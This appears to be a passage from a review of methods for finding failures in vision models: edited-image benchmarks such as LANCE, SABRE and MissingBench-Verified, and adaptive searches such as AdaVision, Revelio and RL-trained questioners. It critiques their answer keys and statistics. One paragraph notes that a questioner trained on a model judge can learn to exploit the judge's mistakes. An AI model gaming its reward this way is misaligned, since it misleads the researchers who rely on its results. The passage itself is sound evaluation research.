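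Prabhu and colleagues started with 750 photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. LANCE produced 781 edited pictures from them. As a control, the team had the generator rebuild each photograph without an edit, and as a baseline they replaced random words in the captions.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Rebuilt without an edit | Random word replaced | LANCE edits |
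|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Rebuilding the photographs had almost no effect, so the overall look of the generator's images did not cause the drop. This control can't rule out that the edits damaged the pictures, since rebuilding a photograph doesn't require the generator to draw anything new.

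Fifteen people then rated 50 of the edited pictures. They gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 for changing only what the edit required, and 3.7 for making the requested change. They judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time, though 50 pictures are too few to estimate this share precisely. The remaining 5% matters because the drops in accuracy are small. If 5% of the edits removed the labelled object, that alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points, out of a drop of nearly six, and could explain ConvNeXt's whole drop of 4.2 points.

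The averages in the table also lose some of the benefit of pairing. Prabhu and colleagues subtract the accuracy on all the originals from the accuracy on all the edited pictures, but some classes produced more usable edits than others. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of one class right and 65% of another, and each class has the same number of photographs, so the average is 80%. If the harder class yields twice as many edited pictures, the average on the edited pictures is 75%, even if no edit changes an answer. Comparing each edited picture with its own original would avoid this. The team did so for a second measure, the change in the classifier's probability for the correct class.

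By that measure, background edits had the largest effect. Human raters also scored them lowest for making the requested change, at 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Some of their effect may therefore come from bad edits.

Other edits changed more in the picture than in the caption. When "woman" became "lifeguard" in the caption, the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscle. Replacing a typewriter with a stapler removed the space bar that the classifier was supposed to recognise.

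LANCE still produced useful failure hypotheses. ResNet-50 became less confident that a picture showed a dog sled when the dogs' breed changed, even to another popular sled-dog breed. Accuracy also fell when photographs of sunglasses were changed to paintings, so the team made the same change across all 15 classes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player".

### How SABRE builds its cases

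SABRE (Lan and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether vision-language models rely on what is usually true of a scene. A researcher first writes a task design in ordinary language, describing what to test, what the edit should change and what must stay the same. GPT-5.4 turns this into a specification for each case, which for an edited pair includes an editing instruction. A program rejects specifications with missing or inconsistent entries.

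Image models make the pictures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash filters out the cases it can answer. Reviewers can then repair a faulty picture instead of rejecting it. A reviewer draws a box around the fault, an image model redraws only that patch, and the program blends it into the picture. This preserves the rest of the scene better than editing the whole picture again. Lan and colleagues estimate that 100 finished cases with an unexpected object cost $43 to $55 in model use and take 1.5 to 2.9 hours of human work.

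The finished benchmark has 600 images and 1,000 questions, divided into four groups of 100 cases.

| Type of case | Pictures per case | What counts as correct | Score from random guessing | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected object | 2 | Four yes/no answers | 6.25% | 0–10% |
| Unexpected material | 2 | Four yes/no answers | 6.25% | 28–52% |
| Unusual number of parts | 1 | The exact number | Near 0% | 14–26% |
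| Question the picture can't answer | 1 | "Unknown", from four options | 25% | 11–58% |

The overall scores, from 17.8% for Grok 4.3 to 31.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, are macro accuracies, the plain average of each model's four scores. Only the cases with unexpected objects or materials include questions about both versions of a picture, so only half the benchmark consists of edited pairs.

### Four answers that must all be right

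In the case where a bagel replaces a roll of tape, the model has to say that the first picture shows tape and no bagel, and that the edited picture shows a bagel and no tape. It gets credit only if all four answers are right. A model that flips a coin for each answer succeeds with probability

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%

A model that always says "yes" gets half the questions right but no cases. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right gets 66% of the cases.

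Four of the six models scored below 6.25% on unexpected objects, which is worse than coin-flipping, because they usually said that the replaced object was still there. Grok 4.3's tendency to answer "yes" helps to explain its errors. Before the edit, it correctly reported the expected object in 97% of cases, but it also reported the unexpected one, which wasn't there yet, in 38%. This tendency can't explain all its errors, since it reported the replaced object in 93% of the edited pictures.

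Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite tendency. It missed the expected object in 28% of the original pictures, but had the top score, 10%, for recognising that an object was gone. This may partly be because it was more likely to answer "no".

Low scores on the counting cases are harder to interpret because they don't distinguish miscounting from assuming the usual number. In the published dataset, *SABRE Prior*, more than half of these questions ask about animals' legs, with correct answers as high as 15. A model that counts ten legs on a cow with 11 has miscounted, but it hasn't assumed the cow has the usual four. For one question, the correct answer is the usual number, 32 white squares on a chessboard.

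### What filtering by one model does to the scores

Lan and colleagues' estimates show how much the filter makes SABRE's scores differ from ordinary error rates. Of every 100 candidates with an unexpected object, about 50 pass the filter. Reviewers accept 30 of those as they are, repair 10 and reject 10. If the 50 discarded candidates were also valid, Gemini was right on about 50 of 90 valid candidates, or 56%, but it scored 0% on the finished set of these cases.

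Even the 56% figure is for scenes that GPT-5.4 designed to mislead. According to the notes published with the dataset, it does not represent how often such scenes occur. Gemini scored between 60.3% and 90.0% on five other benchmarks that test similar conflicts but did not use Gemini as a filter. Their scoring rules differ from SABRE's, so the comparison is only approximate.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is also one of the six models that SABRE scores. It came fourth with 22.3%, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that its role as the filter partly explains its low score. Filtering with a model that is also being scored is unfair to that model. If two equally good models each fail on 20 of 100 pictures and share ten of those failures, and a researcher keeps only the 20 pictures that the first model fails on, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. The filter discards the ten pictures that only the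 second model fails on.

The disadvantage can extend to related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared model rankings before and after using one model to filter test questions. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model never moved up in the ranking.

Filtering may also leave questions that are easy for a different model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers tried to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. They filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, got just 20.4% of the remaining questions right. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, got 51.5%. Overall, SABRE's other five models had no such advantage over Gemini.

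In the control with 20 real photographs, Lan and colleagues tested only Gemini, the model that did the filtering. They also didn't ask it about the unedited photographs, so the results can't show whether Gemini could count the parts before the edit.

### Parts that are no longer there

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 452 photographs of ordinary objects, each edited to remove one part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout or an aircraft's tail fin. Each edited photograph is paired with its original. The team chose the photographs by hand and did not use model failures to select them. They made 64% of the edits with Nano Banana 2, a Google image editor, and 36% with a manual eraser.

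Three annotators looked at all 904 pictures in shuffled order, without being told which had been edited. Like the models, they judged whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The team redid an edit if at least two annotators still saw the part or found obvious signs of editing. They also sent a pair back if two annotators could not see the part in the original. This happened to 21 pairs.

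On the final set, annotators' answers were correct 97.6% of the time for edited pictures and every time for the originals. These results confirm that the part is visibly missing from the edited pictures, but they overstate how well people would do on new ones, because the same answers determined which edits were redone.

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested nine models released that year. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the original pictures, so poor picture quality or unfamiliar part names can explain few of their errors on the edited ones. On the edited pictures, where the correct answer was "not visible", accuracy ranged from 39.6% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70.1% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54.2%. All nine models missed the same 73 removals, and all nine got another 72 right.

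No model filtered the pictures, so these figures can be read as error rates for this kind of removal. They are not error rates for broken objects in general, because people chose the objects and parts. The 452 pairs come from only 175 photographs, some of which the team used up to ten times, removing a different part each time. This makes the results somewhat less certain than they would be with 452 separate photographs.

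Naming the part in the question might encourage a wrong answer. To check this, the team asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models left out the removed part 51% to 80% of the time, but 10% to 14% of the time they also left out parts that were present. After subtracting those ordinary omissions, Luo and colleagues estimated detection rates of 40% to 67%, and the models ranked in the same order as before. Naming the part therefore explains little of the failure.

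A single changed answer is weak evidence because these models may answer differently when asked the same question again. When the team repeated the question about the same edited pictures, GLM 5.3 FlashX switched between "not visible" and another answer on 22% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5%. The switches largely cancelled out, and no model's overall rate moved by more than four points. Claims about the whole set are therefore much more reliable than claims about one pair.

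Luo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated object-detector report that the part had not been found. Average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 57.7% when the report came before the question, and to 66.1% when it came after the model's first answer with a request to reconsider. Even in the second case, models left between 44% and 85% of their initial errors uncorrected. The team gave the report only for edited pictures, where it was true, so some of the improvement may come from models accepting the report whether or not it is correct.

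### Did the edit change only one thing?

| | LANCE | SABRE | MissingBench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pictures | ImageNet photographs | Mostly generated | Photographs |
| Correct answer after the edit | Stays the same | Changes in the paired cases | Changes |
| Human check | 15 people rated 50 edits | Reviewers checked every finished case | Three annotators checked every pair |
| Did the checkers know the intended answer? | They saw the label and the edit | Yes, and Gemini's answers too | No |
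| Control for the editing process | Photographs rebuilt without an edit | 20 cases from edited photographs | Untouched originals |

MissingBench-Verified has the strongest evidence that its answer key is right, because people who did not know the intended answers reached them from the pictures alone. SABRE's reviewers could see the intended answers while checking, which makes it easier to accept an unclear picture. Lan and colleagues estimate that 20 of every 50 SABRE candidates that survived the filter needed repair or rejection. A filter that keeps pictures a model answers wrongly also keeps pictures in which the edit failed, because a correct description of such a picture is counted as an error.

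LANCE has the best control for the generator's general effect on a picture, but it checked only a small sample of its edits by hand. It also used CLIP both to check the edits and as one of the classifiers it tested. The check favours pictures in which CLIP detects a change, and this may have contributed to CLIP's drop of eight points, the largest of the four.

Newer image editors still change too much. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 editors on pictures of simple shapes, where the correct result is known for every pixel. When an edit should have covered more than about 6% of the picture, the editors typically changed one to eight times as many pixels as necessary. For the smallest edits, under about 0.1% of the picture, they changed 50 to 1,400 times as many. Nano Banana 2, which both SABRE and MissingBench-Verified used, had the highest overall score, at only 17.1%.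 A slight colour shift in the background seldom affects whether a kettle has a spout, but it means the two pictures differ in more than the spout.

Programs can check for such changes automatically. Ding and colleagues mark the region that should change, then require that more than 10% of the pixels inside it and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. The results matched two human annotators' judgments on 90% and 95% of 128 edits. However, the annotators accepted most of the edits, so accepting every edit would also have matched their judgments often. The 30% limit also allows large changes outside the marked region. When the team switched to another image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. It fell to 0.53 when they instead replaced the language model that chose what to edit and judged the answers.

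*SafetyPairs* (2025) checks the meaning of each edited picture instead of its pixels. A language model writes about five yes/no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A vision-language model answers them, and the program rejects the edit if any answer is wrong. This check would work badly for edits that remove parts. The models that Luo and colleagues tested overlooked 30% to 60% of the removals, so they would reject many good edits and keep mostly the removals that are easy to notice.

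Edits can also leave traces that people overlook. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell edited pictures from originals using the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The classifier worked as well with activations for a region far from the removed part (AUC 0.734) as with those for the region where the part had been (AUC 0.727). The editing had therefore affected more than the missing part, possibly because the generative editor redrew the whole picture and often changed its resolution.

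Such traces probably don't explain why models report a removed part as visible, since they are more likely to reveal an edit than to hide it. But a loss of fine detail could make a model rely more on what similar pictures usually show. Luo and colleagues could test this by passing each original through the same editor without removing anything, much as Duan and colleagues did for VLTest and Wang and colleagues for their ordinary comparison pictures.

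## Searches that use each answer to choose the next test

A fixed benchmark such as MissingBench-Verified includes some pictures that every model gets right. To reduce the number of such wasted tests, an adaptive search uses the answers so far to choose the next test. For example, if a detector has just missed a stop sign in snow, the next pictures might show other signs in snow.

### Pursuing a known weakness or exploring

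*ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents a tool for testing language models, defines adaptive testing in terms of a history. After t tests, the history is

H = {(x₁, e₁), (x₂, e₂), …, (xₜ, eₜ)}

where xᵢ is a test and eᵢ is 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 otherwise. An adaptive search uses H to choose the next test. A fixed benchmark asks the same questions whatever H contains.

A search with a limited number of tests has to divide them between testing near known failures (exploitation) and trying something different (exploration). It may report many versions of one failure if it only exploits, and it does no better than random testing if it only explores.

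One solution is to put both aims into a single score. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, ranks possible scenes by

score = α · p + (1 − α) · d

Here p is the predicted probability that the model fails on the scene, and d measures how far the scene is from those already tested. The weight α balances the two terms and changes during the search.

Another solution is to reserve some of the tests for exploration. Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, searched for the weaknesses of a small vision-language model to decide what to train it on next. Their program draws pictures from each of n collections with a probability proportional to

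0.35 / n + 0.65 · r

where r is the model's failure rate on that collection so far. Suppose there are two collections, and the model fails on 40% of charts and 5% of street photographs. Charts get 0.175 + 0.26 = 0.435 and street photographs get 0.175 + 0.0325 = 0.2075, so about two-thirds of the next pictures are charts. Without the first term, charts would make up eight-ninths, and the search would take longer to notice a rare failure in the street photographs.

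In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much adaptive search helps. They first ran the exhaustive test that adaptive methods are meant to avoid, generating pictures of dogs for all 1,032 combinations of viewpoint, colour, time of day, location and weather, and recording how often a classifier recognised a dog in each. They could then run different searches on these recorded results and see what each one missed.

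Their adaptive search used Bayesian optimization. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the classifier's accuracy on untested combinations, and the search then tests the combination that seems most likely to be worse than the worst one found. The search found all 103 of the lowest-accuracy combinations after about 300 tests, while random selection would have found about 30 in the same number of tests. Combinatorial testing, the method PromptAttack uses, did little better than random selection, although unlike adaptive search it guarantees coverage of small combinations.

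This is a rare direct measurement of coverage, but it applies only to the listed attributes and to pictures from one generator. Nobody could compute the full table for a longer list.

### How AdaVision moves towards failures

Gao and colleagues' tool AdaVision relies on a person to guide the search. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B. The target model runs on these photographs, and the user marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the topic with the failures.

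The tool first picks up to three of the labelled photographs. The chance of picking a photograph is proportional to

1 − y · s

where y is −1 if the model failed and +1 if it passed, and s is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a failure gets a weight of 1.9 and a pass gets 0.1, so the tool is 19 times as likely to pick the failure. It then combines the vectors of the chosen photographs, with random weights, into one image vector q_i. The new query lies between this vector and the topic's vector, q_t:

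q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] · q_i + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] · q_t

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query retrieves photographs that look like the earlier failures when λ is near 0, and is close to the original words when λ is near 1. At λ = 0.5, it points halfway between the two vectors. The sines keep the query on the arc that joins the vectors, so all three have the same length.

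If the detector's first failures are stop signs covered in snow, the new query will tend to find more snowy stop signs, even though the user never typed "snow". The tool removes near-duplicates of earlier photographs. It also trains a small classifier on the user's labels and uses it to rank probable failures first.

AdaVision also uses test results to find new topics. It gives GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a list of topics the user has explored. The topics that caused the most failures come last, because the end of a prompt had more influence on GPT-3's output. GPT-3 suggests new topics, and the user chooses which to test. Of the 34 people who used these suggestions in a study, 24 found them helpful.

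### What people found with it

In that study, Gao and colleagues asked 40 people to each test one of three systems: ViT-H/14 (a large image classifier), Google's commercial object detector, or an image captioning model. Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a version that searched only by the topic's name, in random order. They tested a different kind of object or scene in each round.

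In rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, people found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as without it. They were told to leave a topic after eight or ten failures, so they could not inflate the total by staying with one weakness. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one topic with that many failures, compared with 16 without it. Twelve found two or more such topics with AdaVision, and only one did without it.

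The simpler version lacked the adaptive queries, the topic suggestions and the automatic sorting, so the study can't show which of the three helped most. A smaller experiment tested the adaptive queries separately, with one of the researchers labelling the first 100 photographs for each of 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana". Adaptive queries found significantly more failures than searching with the topic's name alone, and their advantage appeared once a few failures had been found to base new queries on.

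Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, which groups errors in a validation set. Each tool supplied five descriptions for each of six ImageNet classes. For every description, the team retrieved photographs that AdaVision's users had not already seen and labelled the first 50 that fitted it.

| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate of ViT-H/14 | Failure rate of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
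| Class name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with two ways of writing descriptions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The paper summarises this as failure rates two to three times as high as Domino's, but the ratio for ViT-H/14 is above three. The figures exclude descriptions that made no sense or named the wrong object. Domino's descriptions were written in two ways, and a third of them were excluded with one and over 60% with the other.

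Domino used ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 photographs per class. ViT-H/14 misclassified about six of them in each of these classes, hardly enough to form five meaningful groups. AdaVision could search billions of photographs, and a person had spent about 20 minutes on each class. The comparison therefore shows the value of more data and human effort, as well as of adapting each test to earlier answers.

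Domino's automatic descriptions were also weak. One, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", described a clear group, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched it. AdaVision's users could revise a topic after seeing how the model did on new photographs.

### Revelio searches combinations of concepts

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, replaced the person with rules. Their tool, Revelio, builds scenes from a list of concepts, such as a cyclist, a nearby obstruction or fog, so it knows what each scene contains. It calls a set of concepts C a failure mode if

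P(wrong answer | the scene contains C) ≥ 60%

This definition doesn't account for the model's average failure rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 45% of randomly chosen driving scenes, so a set can count as a failure mode for that model when its failure rate is only 15 percentage points higher.

The driving tests use 30 concepts, which form about a billion (2³⁰) sets. Many are impossible, such as rain with a clear sky, but the rest are still far too many to test. Each search could use at most 1,000 answers. Revelio used five scenes to estimate each set's failure rate, so it could test 200 sets.

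Its simpler method is a beam search. It tests each concept alone, keeps the five most promising, adds one more concept to each in every possible way, and repeats. To choose which sets to keep, it gives each one the value

value = failure rate − λ · (largest overlap with a set already chosen)

The overlap of two sets is the number of concepts they share divided by the number of different concepts in both together. Here is one step with invented numbers, where the search keeps two sets and λ is 0.5:

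| Set | Failure rate | Value for first choice | Value for second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, near obstruction, rain | 100% | 1.00 | Already chosen |
| Cyclist, near obstruction, fog | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Far debris, green light, cloud | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 |

The search first picks the set with the highest failure rate, the cyclist in rain, because there is no earlier choice to overlap with. The cyclist in fog and the cyclist in rain contain four distinct concepts between them and share two, an overlap of 0.5. This lowers the fog set's value below that of the debris set, which shares no concepts with the cyclist in rain. The search therefore adds a fourth concept to the cyclist in rain and to the debris set. It still reports the cyclist in fog as a failure mode, because its 80% failure rate is above the threshold.

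The method assumes that a set with many failures will still have many after the search adds a concept, which isn't always true. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 27% of the scenes with a near obstruction and 17% of those with a traffic cone, but on only 6% across seven sets that contained both. A beam search can also miss a failure that arises only when two harmless-looking concepts occur together, because it may discard both early.

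### Thompson sampling

Revelio's second method uses half the budget for beam search and then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts a failure rate for every untested set and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Its predictions are more certain for sets that share concepts with tested ones.

Thompson sampling uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to explore. For each candidate set, the program draws a random failure rate from the model's plausible range, then tests the set with the highest draw. Suppose set A has a predicted failure rate of 70%, give or take 5 points, and set B has 50%, give or take 20. If the draws are independent, B's will be higher about one time in six. The program therefore usually tests A but sometimes tests B, in case the prediction for B is too low. It adds each result to the data and refits the model, which reduces the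 uncertainty in areas it has already tested.

Chaudhary and colleagues recommend this method for failures with several interacting causes, but their default model is poorly suited to finding them. It measures the similarity of two sets by counting the concepts they share, which makes each prediction a sum of one contribution per concept. It therefore can't predict that two concepts that are harmless separately will cause errors together. A more flexible version found about half as many failure modes in driving, perhaps because 200 sets are too few to learn interactions from.

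### Driving scenes

CARLA, a driving simulator, renders each scene from the driver's position. The prompt gives the car's speed as 15 miles per hour, and the target model has to choose between making an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. For some of the models, the table shows the share of the 200 tested sets that counted as failure modes.

| Target model | Random search | Beam search | Thompson sampling |
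|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, low thinking | 1.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high thinking | 1.5% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% |

Chaudhary and colleagues report that Revelio finds, on average, three to five times as many failure modes as random search. In driving, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 16. It was smallest for the models with the most failures, because random search finds failures easily when they are common.

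These failures were repeatable. The team took the ten worst sets from each search and rendered 20 new scenes for each. The sets from Thompson sampling failed 94% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the model, and those from beam search failed 74% to 100% of the time.

They were less varied than you would expect from the counts. For Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking, all five of the top sets from Thompson sampling contained far debris and a particular simulated town, and four of them added another concept. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which searches for failures of image generators, looks instead for minimal concepts that are enough to cause a failure. That approach would merge many of these overlapping sets.

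The town ranked among the five concepts with the highest failure rates for all six model settings the team compared, which is suspicious because the choice of map shouldn't affect the right answer. The models may have trouble with narrow streets, or the simulator may draw or place objects oddly on that map. Photographs of debris on real roads could help settle the question.

Revelio also checked whether Gemini 3 Flash saw the hazard by asking it to mark statements about each scene as true or false before choosing an action. The model recognised a nearby obstruction 98% of the time, so most of its errors in those scenes came from choosing the wrong action. It recognised that the car was approaching an intersection only 21% of the time, so the problem in those scenes was perception.

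### Rules as the answer key

Rules about what each driving scene contains determine the correct action. An obstacle in the lane two to four metres ahead requires an emergency stop, and a green light on a clear road means continue. If the light is green but there is such an obstacle, the obstacle takes priority.

The researchers checked the rules by simulating the target model's chosen action in 200 scenes. The car hit the obstacle every time the model chose "continue" with something in the car's path or "slow down" for a near obstacle. In one such case, Gemini 3 Flash classified a cyclist as not close enough to require a stop, and the simulated car hit the cyclist.

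A simulation can't confirm that too much caution is a mistake, because the car just stops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an emergency stop for a barrier 15 to 25 metres away in fog, and Revelio counted this as a failure. At its speed, the car would have reached the barrier in about two to four seconds, so how serious the mistake was is a matter of judgment.

The rules were less reliable indoors, where the target model had to decide whether a kitchen contained a particular hazard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the scenes from descriptions of 33 concepts. Beam search marked 2% to 13% of sets as failure modes, compared with at most 1.5% for random search, but many of these failures did not recur on new pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only 2% of the time when retested on the ten worst sets from beam search. Failures recurred more often on the worst sets from Thompson sampling, but the average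 failure rate was still below the 60% threshold for six of the eight model settings.

Small samples explain some of this. If a model fails on 20% of the pictures from a set, it has a 5.8% chance of failing on at least three of five. If all 200 sets were like that, Revelio would wrongly report about 12 of them as failure modes. But chance can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a model that fails on 2% of a set's pictures would almost never fail on three of five. Either the pictures or the model's behaviour must have changed between the search and the retest.

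The researchers also tried ten pictures per set, which halved the number of sets they could test. Beam search then found no indoor failure modes for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger samples would have removed some false alarms, but the error rate across all tested pictures also fell, from 19.0% to 0.7%, apparently because the search tested fewer sets and never reached the combinations that cause errors.

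Two of the researchers then reviewed 200 of the indoor pictures, on which the target model had made 21 errors. Four of the errors involved faulty pictures, such as one of a tipped glass with no spilled water. Seven more involved pictures of a toddler near a covered electrical outlet. The rule's answer for these, "no shock risk", was debatable, and in several of them the cover was hard to see. More than half of the apparent errors were therefore doubtful.

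### Training a model to ask harder questions

Jain and colleagues' system learns from each answer by changing the weights of the questioner, the model that writes the tests, whereas Revelio keeps a list of results. The questioner receives a photograph and writes two questions about it. The target model answers them, and a third model, the verifier, checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct. In the main experiment, the questioner and the target were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the verifier was the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, and the 1,000 photographs came from COCO.

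The questioner's reward for a question is

R = a · (m + w) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the verifier accepts the question and 0 if it doesn't. A valid question is clear, asks one thing, requires the picture and has one unambiguous answer. C is 1 if the target's answer is correct. The questioner therefore gets a positive reward only for valid questions that the target gets wrong, and a penalty of b for invalid ones.

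The terms m and w reward variety. To calculate m, the program compares the new question with earlier questions the target got wrong about the same photograph, and subtracts the highest similarity from 1. The term w is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of recorded questions that began with the same two words. With a = 1, a successful question with a similarity of 0.3 and an opening used four times before scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A near-copy with a similarity of 0.95 and an opening used 99 times scores 0.06.

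During training, the questioner writes several alternative sets of questions for a photograph. The training method makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Jain and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each one did:

| Reward for variety | Valid questions the target got wrong | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 108 |
| Meaning only | 56.5% | 118 |
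| Meaning and opening words | 47.6% | 126 |

Without a reward for variety, the questioner settled on a few types of question that usually worked, such as those beginning "How many". With the full reward, it succeeded less often but covered more skills.

### Why 126 skills are not 126 failures

In their conclusion, Jain and colleagues say their method found 16% more failures than the best baseline, 126 against 109. Both numbers count the skills that the questions tested, whether or not the target model answered correctly. For every valid question, a vision-language model listed the skills needed to answer it, such as reading a label or judging a position. A program pooled the lists from all methods, merged near-duplicates and grouped the rest by topic, and a language model named each group. A skill counted for a method if more than 20 of that method's questions needed it.

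The untrained questioner was the baseline that covered 109 skills, and it had the lowest failure rate of any method, 32.2%. The version with the highest failure rate, 50.7%, also covered 109 skills and had first studied questions from existing benchmarks. The questioner covered more skills when it asked more questions per photograph, with 78 skills for one question, 126 for two and 137 for four.

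The failure rates are better evidence that training helped. Averaged over skills with more than 100 questions, the failure rate was 48.3% for the questioner with 126 skills and 40.4% for the strongest method without this kind of training, so the gain did not come from a few weak skills. However, the trained versions missed six skills that other methods covered, so using several methods together would have covered more skills.

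The failure rate may also have risen because the questions became harder to understand. Early in training, they were short and named the object directly. A later question was about which traffic light was immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model that gets this wrong may have failed to see the traffic light or to follow the question. To show a systematic failure of vision, the researchers would need to compare results on this question with results on an equally complicated question about something easier to see.

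Gemini 3 Flash, which did the final scoring, agreed with human judges on 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether an answer was wrong. The 25% disagreement rate is much larger than the gap of about eight points between the methods. This disagreement would undermine the comparison only if Gemini's mistakes favoured one method, which is possible if it scores complicated questions less accurately.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varies the questions from the start by combining 24 visual abilities, such as counting or recognising colours, with eight ways of making a test harder, such as rewording the question, adding a negation or slightly altering the picture. The questioner writes several versions for the same picture and ability, and training steers it towards versions the target gets wrong. Over four rounds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 86.6% to 65.5%.

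People answered every question correctly in a separate test, so the questions were answerable. Some tested more than vision, though. One asked how many cars there would be if someone added 20 more, which a model can get wrong through poor arithmetic.

### What each search trusts

A mistake in the answer key does more harm in an adaptive search than in a fixed test. Suppose the key is wrong for one kind of scene that makes up 1% of all pictures. A random test of 1,000 pictures would include about ten pictures of that scene. An adaptive search would record a cluster of failures there and might run hundreds of tests on it.

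| Search | What decides that an answer is wrong | What the search can't go beyond |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | The user | Photographs that CLIP can find |
| Revelio | Rules about the scene's contents | The listed concepts and what the renderer or generator can draw |
| Jain and colleagues' questioner | A larger model from the same family | The chosen set of photographs |
| FuzzingRL | GPT-4o, or a person in uncertain cases | The chosen photographs and 24 listed abilities |

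A person can mark an ambiguous picture as off-topic, which stops the search from following a false lead. But the person has to label results in every round, and two people may apply different standards.

Rules take almost no computation to apply and can't share the target model's blind spots. But a mistake in a rule affects every scene of the same kind, and an adaptive search is good at finding such scenes. For five of the eight model settings, Revelio's top five indoor sets from Thompson sampling included an upright glass with a standing toddler. The rules classify this scene as safe, but the models tend to classify it as risky. Whether that is a real failure depends on how cautious a household robot should be.

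A model judge can handle questions that no fixed rule covers. But a questioner trained on the judge's decisions earns the same reward whether the target or the judge has made the mistake, so it can learn to ask questions that the judge gets wrong. FuzzingRL reduces this risk by asking GPT-4o for five judgments and sending the case to a person if the judgments differ or if GPT-4o reports low confidence. People agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the confident cases and 61% of the others.

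Jain and colleagues' separate final judge can catch some mistakes that the first judge rewarded. Revelio's retest used new scenes but the same rules. It can identify failures that appeared by chance, but a set with a wrong answer in the key would fail again as reliably as one that reveals a real weakness.

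## When the generated picture is wrong or unusual

An image generator may draw a scorpion when prompted for a crayfish, and the target model's correct answer then counts as a failure. The generator may also draw crayfish in a colour that is very rare in nature, which makes the model's error rate on these images a poor estimate of its error rate on photographs. It may also never draw a crayfish in a cooking pot, in which case the test will not detect a model's failures on such images.

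### How wrong pictures can outnumber real failures

Suppose a search generates 1,000 pictures and 30 of them (3%) don't show what the prompt asked for. The target model errs on 1% of the other 970, which gives about ten real failures. On the 30 wrong pictures, a good model names what it sees. Its answer doesn't match the prompt, so the search counts 30 more failures. About 30 of the 40 recorded failures are therefore false. In general,

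false share = g / (g + (1 − g) · e)

Here g is the share of wrong pictures and e is the target model's error rate on correct ones. With g at 3%, the false share rises as the target model improves:

| Target model's error rate on correct pictures | Real failures per 1,000 | False failures per 1,000 | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 3% | 29 | 30 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 76% |
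| 0.1% | 1 | 30 | 97% |

If a model errs on one picture in 1,000, the generator must make fewer than about one mistake in 9,000 pictures to keep the share of reported failures that are false below 10%.

Most searches compare two prompts, such as "a fly" and "a fly on a flower", instead of relying on a single error rate. This cancels out the generator's errors only if they are equally common for both prompts. Suppose the target model errs on 1% of correct pictures for either prompt, but the generator gets 3% of pictures wrong for the first prompt and 8% for the second. If every wrong picture is recorded as a failure, the failure rates are 4.0% and 8.9%, and the generator caused the whole difference.

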